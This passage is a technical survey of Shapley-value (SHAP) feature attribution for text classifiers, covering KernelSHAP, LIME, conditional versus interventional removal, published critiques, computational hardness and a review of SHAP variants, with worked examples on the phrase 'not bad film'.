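Štrumbelj and Kononenko also made the calculation feasible by sampling. For each feature, their program repeatedly draws a random order of the features and a random instance. It runs the model twice per draw, once with the feature's real value and once with its value from the random instance. In both runs, the features earlier in the order keep their real values. The average difference between the two outputs approaches the Shapley value over many draws. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature bring 99%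 of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, but in their tests about a thousand draws gave fairly small errors. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, though one of the models needed more than an hour with 279 features. A film review of a few paragraphs can easily have more tokens than that.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its present name, SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They had already extended Štrumbelj's method to other explanations in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). Their starting point was that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce an explanation of the same form:

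g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the feature's score. The methods differ only in how they choose the scores. Lundberg and Lee proposed three conditions for choosing them:

- **Local accuracy.** The explanation matches the model on the input itself: φ₀ + Σ φᵢ = f(x), summed over the features that are present.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
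- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that feature i's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, φᵢ does not fall.

Their theorem states that only one explanation of this form meets all three conditions, and that its scores are the Shapley values. They concluded that any additive method with other scores must violate local accuracy or consistency. Consistency replaces Shapley's dummy and additivity axioms, following a proof that the economist Peyton Young published in 1985. (The formula printed in the 2017 paper attaches the weights to the wrong coalitions, and for the full coalition it would need the factorial of −1. The version given above is the standard one.)

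Besides the three conditions, the theorem assumes that an explanation gives each feature one number and adds the numbers up, so it offers no reason to prefer such explanations to ones that report interactions. It also assumes that the mapping from coalitions to model inputs has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, but used simpler approximations to calculate it. For each of these definitions, a different set of scores would satisfy the three conditions.

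The published theorem also omits a condition it needs, symmetry. Young's proof uses symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee said it was redundant because consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry as a fourth condition. To see the problem, suppose a program scores the words of "not bad film" only by their marginal contributions in reading order, which gives −0.10, 0.40 and 0. These scores add up to 0.30. They also satisfy consistency, because a word whose marginal contributions all rise must have a higher one in reading order too. The rule meets all three published conditions, yet its scores are not the Shapley values. The uniqueness claim is therefore false without symmetry, though adding the condition is easy and few users would object to it.

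### KernelSHAP

For M tokens there are 2ᴹ coalitions, more than a million for a sentence of 20 tokens. Lundberg and Lee's main practical contribution was KernelSHAP, which treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression and estimates them from a sample of coalitions. The regression looks for the scores that minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over the coalitions S and the inner sum over the tokens in S. The weights, called the Shapley kernel, are

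w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the program turns them into two exact conditions: φ₀ = v(∅), and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅).

It is not obvious that a regression should give the Shapley values, but the reason can be worked out by comparing two tokens, i and j. At the minimum, moving a little credit from j to i cannot improve the fit. This means that the weighted errors for coalitions with i but not j must have the same sum as those for coalitions with j but not i. These coalitions come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither token. Both members of a pair have the same size and weight, and their fitted values differ by exactly φᵢ − φⱼ. So φᵢ − φⱼ must be a weighted average of the differences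 in the model's output:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ]

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the Shapley formula for i gives the same expression. The regression therefore gives the correct difference between any two scores. It also gives the correct total, so every score is correct.

With three tokens, the six remaining weights are all ⅓. "Not" and "bad" differ by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 both with and without "film", so the score for "not" is 0.30 higher than the score for "bad". "Bad" is 0.40 below "film" when "not" is absent and 0.40 above it when "not" is present, so "bad" and "film" have equal scores. Because the total is 0.30, the scores for "not", "bad" and "film" must be 0.30, 0 and 0, as before.

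The regression also shows how well these scores describe the classifier. The scores imply a probability of 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 for "not" by itself, but the classifier gives 0.40. They imply 0.50 for "bad" by itself, but the classifier gives 0.10. The implied probability is 0.40 too high for four of the six partial phrases. Local accuracy guarantees an exact match only for the complete phrase and for no words at all.

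### How KernelSHAP differs from LIME

LIME fits the same kind of linear model to the same kind of data, so the main difference is in the weights. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's weight for a shortened text depends only on how many words are missing. The weight is close to 1 when few are missing and small when nearly all are. The Shapley kernel is symmetric. In a sentence of ten tokens, a coalition of one or nine tokens has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014.

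This can change the explanation substantially. If LIME's weights fall off so quickly that only the full phrase and the versions with one word missing count, the coefficients approach the effect of deleting each word from the full phrase, which is 0.70 for "not", 0.40 for "bad" and 0 for "film". "Bad" now looks like a reason for the positive label. This is reasonable as a measure of what deleting the word would do, whereas the Shapley value of zero measures the word's average effect as the phrase is built up from nothing. The LIME coefficients add up to 1.10, so the intercept has to be −0.30, which cannot be a probability for the empty phrase.

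LIME also doesn't require its scores to add up to the model's output. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, LIME's default version for text uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Lundberg and Lee's exact calculation has no such penalty, though their software allows one. They called LIME's choices heuristic and considered it an advantage that theirs follow from stated conditions. This is a fair point about justification, but it doesn't show that the Shapley kernel suits every use. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves near a particular sentence may have good reason to give little weight to one-word fragments.

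### Sampling error

The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses all 2ᴹ coalitions. When it uses only a sample of them, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, noted that the original method offered no estimate of this uncertainty and no guidance on how many samples to draw. They could not prove that the original method is unbiased, meaning right on average, so they ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all the error came from random variation between runs rather than from bias. They reduced the variation by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, and developed a way to detect when the estimates have settled.

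Sampling can be inefficient even on short inputs. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out that sampling coalitions with replacement can still give an inaccurate estimate after 2ᴹ draws, although evaluating each of the 2ᴹ coalitions once would give the exact answer. No single estimator is best for every dataset. When Chen and colleagues compared several on tabular data, KernelSHAP with paired samples converged fastest for 10 and 79 features. For 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most did better.

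### Faster algorithms for particular models

KernelSHAP only needs to query the model. Algorithms that also use the model's internal structure can often run much faster. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for Shapley explanations, and three of the model-specific ones are particularly common.

**DeepSHAP** is for neural networks and builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a reference input, records how much each neuron's activation differs, and passes credit for the difference in output back through the layers. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), DeepSHAP averages the resulting scores over several reference inputs and needs one backward pass for each.

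**GradientSHAP** also needs a neural network. It averages Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the data. In practice, the program repeatedly draws a baseline and a random point on the straight line from x′ to x, takes the gradient at that point, and multiplies it by x − x′.

Neither DeepSHAP nor GradientSHAP generally gives exact Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), but this is not always true, even for a network with one neuron. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. DeepSHAP splits the credit in proportion to the weights 2 and 1, which gives ⅔ and ⅓, and GradientSHAP gives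 the same result with this baseline. A plot labelled "SHAP" may therefore show numbers that differ from the Shapley values, no matter how long the program runs.

**TreeSHAP** computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles, given a chosen value function. It offers two value functions, which give different scores when features are correlated. Its running time grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this is 80,000 steps, up to a constant factor, whereas enumerating the coalitions of 50 features would mean evaluating about 10¹⁵ of them. TreeSHAP can explain a text classifier that feeds word counts into trees, but not a neural language model.

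*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP as an improvement on the Saabas method, which credits features in the order the tree uses them and violates consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), also on TreeSHAP, argues that the Saabas method must violate consistency because it does not average over all orders. This does not follow without assuming symmetry, since the reading-order rule also uses a single order and is consistent. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order depends on the tree, so changing the model can change the order.

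### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee ran three sets of experiments, none of them on text. In one, they estimated a single feature's score in two decision trees, the first using all 10 of its features and the second using only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older sampling method to reach the same accuracy, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

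In another experiment, a neural network classified handwritten digits, and each method's scores determined which 20% of the pixels to erase to make the network classify an 8 as a 3. Over 20 images, methods closer to the Shapley values changed the network's output more effectively. This tests the scores against the model's behaviour, but only on damaged images.

The third involved people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirty participants read about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. They had to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 read about three men who together won $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the participants had to divide the $5 among them. The Shapley values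 are 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee reported that the most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, so their study tested what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Participants knew the complete rule in both tasks, so the study did not test whether SHAP helps people work out how an unfamiliar model behaves. Dividing money among three men is also close to the problem of fair shares for which Shapley designed his formula. In the sickness task, each symptom gets a score of +1, but removing either one would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, so SHAP scores may be a poor guide to the effect of a change.

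A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) raised a similar concern. The reviewer praised the theory but wrote that the case studies "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and that SHAP's superiority was contentious. As a counterexample, the reviewer described a neuron that responds only to a certain pattern and outputs zero for everything else. If the input is random noise, the neuron outputs zero, and a person might say that no pixel mattered. SHAP might still give positive scores to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. After the revisions, the reviewer wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns.

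## What the axioms leave open

Shapley's axioms determine one way to divide v(N) − v(∅) among the players, but only after someone has chosen the value function v. For a text classifier, this means deciding what should replace the absent words. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several published choices. All of them produce Shapley values, but the values differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi think the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any one choice.

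Suppose the earlier probabilities for "not bad film" came from deleting the absent words, and a second researcher replaces them with a mask token. The classifier now gives 0.30 instead of 0.10 for "bad" alone and for "bad film", and its other outputs stay the same.

| Baseline | v(bad) and v(bad, film) | not | bad | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
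| Mask token | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the mask token, "not" contributes −0.10 if it is added before "bad" and 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 if it is added after, an average of 0.20. "Bad" contributes −0.20 if added first and 0.40 if added second, an average of 0.10. Both rows satisfy every axiom, yet changing only the baseline moves "bad" from no net effect to a third of the total. A SHAP plot is therefore hard to interpret unless its baseline is given.

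### Conditional and interventional removal

Much of the theoretical debate is about tabular data, where a program can fill in absent features from other records. There are three main value functions. In each, x is the input to explain and S is the coalition of features present.

- **Baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest). The absent features take their values from one fixed reference input r.
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The absent features take their values from records drawn at random, whatever the values in S are.
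- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent features take their values only from records that agree with x on S.

Interventional removal would fill the gap in "___ bad film" with the first word of a random review, such as "I". Conditional removal would use a word that occurs before "bad film", such as "very". The two methods give the same result if the features are independent, but the words in a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP in practice computes the interventional one.

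Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is correct. Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½. Under conditional removal, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, which raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes ½, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ¼. Under interventional removal, x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0.

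This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not f, and under conditional removal x₂ changes v even though the model never reads it. Janzing and colleagues reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to study the program is to set some inputs and let the others vary as they usually do. This leads to the interventional formula, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world. They warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

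Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it gave zero weight to seven of the ten features. Conditional removal still gave those seven non-zero scores. Conditional removal is also very sensitive to sparse data. If no other record shares any value with x, conditioning on a single feature leaves only x itself. The first feature added then receives the full attribution, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this.

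Sparsity would be a serious problem for text, because few reviews in any collection share even six consecutive words with a given review. Conditional removal therefore needs a second language model to write plausible replacements for the removed words, and the explanation also depends on that model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional removal because interventional removal mixes values from different records into combinations that never occur, and a model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks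 remained similar.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features that normally move together. In 1% of the records, the first five features took the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. Interventional removal gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal did so far less often. But this criterion was based on how the researchers made the data, not on how the model detected the outliers, so if the model relied on some other feature, a faithful explanation would have counted as wrong.

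Conditional removal gives the same scores to any two models that agree on realistic inputs. This helps someone investigating discrimination, since a lender can't hide a dependence on sex by routing it through marital status, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ get identical scores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the score into a part for the model and a part for the dependence between features.

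Faithfulness concerns the model, which is a reason to prefer interventional or baseline removal. The objection to unrealistic inputs still applies, because most sentences with random words or masks in them are unlike anything a classifier saw in training.

### Choosing what to compare with

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much the results of the published methods can differ. They imagine a moving company that scores job applicants 1 for "hire" or 0 for "don't hire". Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model hires every man, and the other hires only men who lift well. The table gives the exact Shapley values for a man who lifts well, with the value for "male" first and the value for "lifting" second.

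| Where absent features come from | Hires all men | Hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants (SHAP as defined) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Random applicants (KernelSHAP) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Each feature separately at random (QII) | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All values equally likely (IME) | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The first row understates the first model's sexism by half. In the second model, both conditions are necessary, yet three of the four methods give lifting far more credit than being male. Merrick and Taly find this at odds with the symmetry axiom. Janzing and colleagues, replying to a similar example from Sundararajan and Najmi, argue that a value further from the average does more to explain why the output differs from the average. In the hiring example, being male is common and lifting well is less so. Their argument is reasonable as an explanation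 of why this applicant differs from the average applicant, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the hiring rule.

Merrick and Taly propose stating the comparison explicitly. A score is then a feature's share of the difference between f(x) and f(r), where r is a chosen reference. With many references, the score is the average of the single-reference scores, so a program can also report how much those scores vary. For text, r could be an empty string, a neutral review or an earlier draft. If a researcher gave deletion and masking equal weight for "not bad film", "not" would score 0.25 and "bad" 0.05. Conditional removal does not fit this scheme, because its pool of references changes with the coalition.

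Sundararajan and Najmi also favour an explicit baseline, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values computed with one. The theorem needs two further axioms. One requires that scores not depend on a feature's units, and the other that a feature's score not fall when its value rises in a model that never decreases in that feature. The four familiar axioms alone also permit Integrated Gradients. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Shapley values divide the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36. The extra axioms make sense for temperatures and incomes, but a word has no units and no value that can rise. The theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it offers no basis for choosing between masking a word and deleting it.

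### Redundant features and products

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between conditional and interventional removal a catch-22. Conditional removal requires modelling how the features are related, while interventional removal runs the model on inputs it has never learned to handle. The paper cites Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. The same trick would probably work with text classifiers, which can easily detect a mask token.

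Kumar and colleagues also object that the scores depend on how the input is divided into features. They show that, under conditional removal, adding an exact copy of one feature to a model changes the scores of the other features too. The same can happen when a tokenizer splits a word. Suppose "bad" in "not bad film" becomes two tokens, each of which can be predicted with certainty from the other. "Not" now arrives before both halves of "bad" in only a third of the orders, so its score is ⅓ × (−0.10) + ⅔ × 0.70 = 0.43 instead of 0.30. The two halves of "bad" score −0.07 each, so the word as a whole goes from 0 to −0.13, although the classifier's behaviour hasn't changed. One remedy is to treat whole words as players, but the axioms don't require this, and phrases could be chosen instead.

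Their objection to the additivity axiom applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every coalition except the full one has an expected output of zero, so all features share the output equally, whatever their sizes. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores ½. Adding 0.1 to the second feature would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1%. The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, because both factors are needed to produce the output, but it doesn't help in deciding which feature to change. The equal division of the 0.80 interaction between "not" and "bad" is similar, although words don't have sizes.

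### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Two proposals respond to these objections by adding causal knowledge. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. Each order π gets a weight w(π), and the weights sum to one:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(players up to and including i) − v(players before i) ]

Giving every order of the features equal weight produces the ordinary Shapley value. The main version gives weight only to orders that place known causes before their effects, so a cause gets credit for the information it carries about its effects. In a model of income based on census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary score, but it had the largest score of any feature once sex, age, race and native country had to come before features such as marital status and occupation.

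In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders but change the value function. Their v(S) is the expected output after an intervention that sets the features in S in the real world and lets the effects spread to other features. They can then divide a score into a direct effect on the prediction and an indirect effect through other features. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, intervene only on the numbers that enter the program.

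The model f = x₁ with two identical features shows how these proposals differ. For the input (1, 1), the scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |
| Asymmetric, if x₁ causes x₂ | ½ | 0 |
| Asymmetric, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | ½ | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | ¼ | ¼ |

In the fourth row, all the credit goes to a feature that the model never reads. This may be the right answer for a lawyer asking whether a person's sex ultimately affected a decision, but it is wrong about what the model used.

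Neither method transfers easily to text, because it is hard to define a causal graph of the words in a film review. Frye, Rowat and Feige suggest using time order for data such as sensor readings. In text, however, reading order is not causal order, since a writer may choose "not" because "bad" is coming. Many classifiers also process all the words together.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

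Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), judge Shapley scores by a standard from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They found classifiers in which irrelevant features had non-zero scores, relevant features scored zero, or both. In some, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one.

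*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with only two features. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ = 1, the output is always 1, so x₁ alone is sufficient to determine the output and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with x₁ known, 1.25 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. Adding x₁ raises the average output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, and these changes average to a score of 0. Adding x₂ raises the average output by 0.50 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so x₂ scores 0.25. The features are independent, so conditional and interventional removal give the same result.

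The example is a weaker objection to the score for x₂ than to the score of zero for x₁. The feature x₂ is irrelevant only when x₁ = 1. It has a large effect when x₁ = 0, and the Shapley value includes situations in which x₁ is still unknown. The zero for x₁ comes from the same kind of cancellation that gives "bad" a score of zero in "not bad film".

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with smooth numerical outputs. Their proofs assume that features are independent and that all values are equally likely, which is not true of text, but the same failure can also occur when Shapley values are computed by deleting words. Suppose a classifier gives "allegedly superb" a 0.60 chance of being positive, "allegedly" alone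 0.60, "superb" alone 0.90 and no words 0.30. "Allegedly" then has a Shapley value of 0 and "superb" has 0.30. Yet deleting "superb" from the full phrase would leave the output at 0.60, while deleting "allegedly" would raise it to 0.90.

The critics have changed their view of what is wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole idea of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame only the value function. They replace the expected output with a function v(S) that is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature case, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They prove that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which has almost the same title as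 Merrick and Taly's paper, adopts this value function.

The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. They are also hard to compute, even for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. For "not bad film", if deletion is the only permitted change and any probability above 0.50 counts as positive, "not" and "bad" score ½ each and "film" scores 0. This is arguably a better explanation than the original one. But if any word in the vocabulary could fill a gap, guaranteeing a prediction might require keeping nearly the whole text, and then all the words would score about the same.

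Létoffé and colleagues also tested a correction that needs less computation and averages whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the corrected version never did. They acknowledge that the corrected version is not guaranteed to avoid such errors.

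### What a score implies about changing the input

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output, though people often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen even with one feature. Their model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is 2. But 2 is also the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it.

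Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalize this to every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. Second, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

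The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the scores can guarantee being right more often than a coin toss in both cases. With one feature, this is because the score is f(x) minus an average over the baseline, which fixes the height of the curve at x relative to that average but not its slope.

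The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside a small neighbourhood of that value. Second, the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near x with a wide range of behaviour further away, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every such model, so the scores could still be informative about the models that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets and found that the methods could also fail in practice.

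Whether the theorem applies to text depends on what counts as a feature. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP work on the continuous vectors that represent words, so the theorem can apply to them directly. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would also extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. That would cover replacing "bad" with another word, but not a game in which each word is only present or absent. The practical warning still holds in such a game, since "bad" scores zero in "not bad film" even though deleting it halves the probability.

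They advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. Someone who wants to know how the output changes without the word "bad" can delete it and run the classifier once. SHAP needs many more runs and answers that question less directly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns retrained models. When two features are strongly correlated, one model may rely more on the first while an equally accurate model relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it can't be stable unless it leaves some pairs unranked. The paper includes a computer-checked proof. The result matters to anyone who retrains a text classifier and expects the same words to rank highest. It doesn't undermine explanations of a single fixed model, because a faithful explanation should change when the model does.

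### The difficulty of exact computation

Computer scientists have also studied when exact SHAP scores can be computed in a reasonable time. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP can be intractable, meaning that no fast method is known, even for linear and logistic regression. The difficulty for linear regression comes from the relationships between features, but exact scores for logistic regression are hard to compute even when the features are independent.

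*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three value functions. For decision trees and linear regression, baseline and interventional scores take polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Conditional scores for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the probabilities come from a dataset. The same contrast holds for weighted automata, which read a sequence of symbols and multiply by a matrix for each one. For neural networks, including the recurrent networks used in some text models, exact scores are computationally hard even with a single fixed baseline.

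Marzouk and colleagues do not list transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models. Transformers contain layers much like those of the networks in the study, so it would be surprising if their SHAP scores were easier to compute. Someone could fit a weighted automaton to a language model and compute the automaton's scores exactly, but those scores would explain the automaton rather than the language model itself.

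These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. Eight runs of a classifier are still enough to explain "not bad film" exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the usual limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. For longer texts, random sampling can still come close, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's bound of about 65,000 draws per feature does not depend on the type of model. Hardness is therefore mainly a reason to report the sampling error. It is a more serious obstacle for conditional removal, where even a single value v(S) can be difficult to calculate.

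### Transformers and additive scores

A SHAP explanation adds up one number per token, which raises the question of whether a transformer could ever work that way. Leemann and colleagues, in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), prove that a transformer with one layer cannot. They consider models of the form

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σ wᵢ(tᵢ)

where b is a constant and wᵢ(t) is a fixed score for token t at position i. No single-layer transformer matches such a model on every sequence up to its maximum length, unless the scores are zero at every position after the first.

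The proof compares sequences that repeat one token. In an additive model, if "great" has a non-zero score at the third position, "great great great" must produce a different output from "great great". Attention, however, takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. If position is ignored, the average of three identical vectors equals the average of two, so the output cannot change.

This result is about text models specifically. It rules out treating SHAP scores as fixed word effects that carry over from one text to another. It does not prove that the scores are wrong, because SHAP calculates new scores for each text and requires them to match the model only on the full text and on the empty coalition. If "great" scores 0.20 in one review, it may score quite differently in the next, and a second "great" need not add another 0.20. The result also means that a method's success on additive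 models, where the right scores are known, is weak evidence that it will work on a transformer.

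## Reviews of explanation methods for language models

Researchers have built dozens of SHAP variants, many of them for tables, images or graphs, so someone with a text classifier has to work out which ones apply. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 methods with this problem in mind in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*. They say earlier reviews either mentioned SHAP only briefly or covered five to nine Shapley methods in detail.

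### How the review chose its methods

Mosca and colleagues looked for SHAP-based methods among papers citing Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, assuming that any such method would cite it. In May 2022, Google Scholar listed about 6,900 citing papers, roughly 3,200 of them from 2021. The researchers manually reviewed those with at least 15 citations, or at least 10 for papers from 2021 and 2022, and added papers they already knew. They kept only papers that introduced a new method, which excluded the many that simply apply SHAP, and left out uses of Shapley values unrelated to explanation.

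The ten-citation threshold saved time but favored popular papers. A paper from January 2022 had only about four months to reach it. Mosca and others presented GrammarSHAP at a workshop that year and probably included it in their review because they already knew about it.

Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) studied about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models and found SHAP and LIME much more common in other fields than in language processing. They attribute this largely to familiar, well-documented software, which they consider the wrong reason to choose a method.

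### Five categories

Mosca and colleagues sort SHAP-based methods by how they differ from the original SHAP. Their table lists 41 methods in 32 rows, because one row covers most of the SHAP software library and another covers two related methods. The library's row has no category, and 21 of the other 31 rows have more than one.

| Category | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | 10 | h-SHAP, for images |
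| Different models | 8 | TreeSHAP, for decision trees |
| Changed assumptions | 11 | Asymmetric Shapley values |
| Different kinds of explanation | 13 | Data Shapley, for training examples |
| Faster estimation | 15 | SurrogateSHAP |

Methods designed for a particular type of input use the structure of the data. h-SHAP, for example, checks large areas of an image first and skips the smaller areas inside any that have no effect on the output. For text, Mosca and colleagues think scoring single words oversimplifies because a word's contribution depends so much on its context. They prefer methods such as HEDGE, which repeatedly divides a text into shorter phrases and scores each one.

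SurrogateSHAP trains an ensemble of decision trees to approximate the black box and then runs TreeSHAP on the trees. This is much faster than explaining the black box directly, but wherever the approximation is poor, the scores describe only the trees and not the black box.

Mosca and colleagues begin the category of changed assumptions by claiming that SHAP treats features as independent and that the symmetry axiom already assumes this. The claim about symmetry is questionable, because the axiom only requires equal scores for features that have equal effects in every coalition, and features can have equal effects whether or not they are correlated. Independence matters for interventional removal, which KernelSHAP uses.

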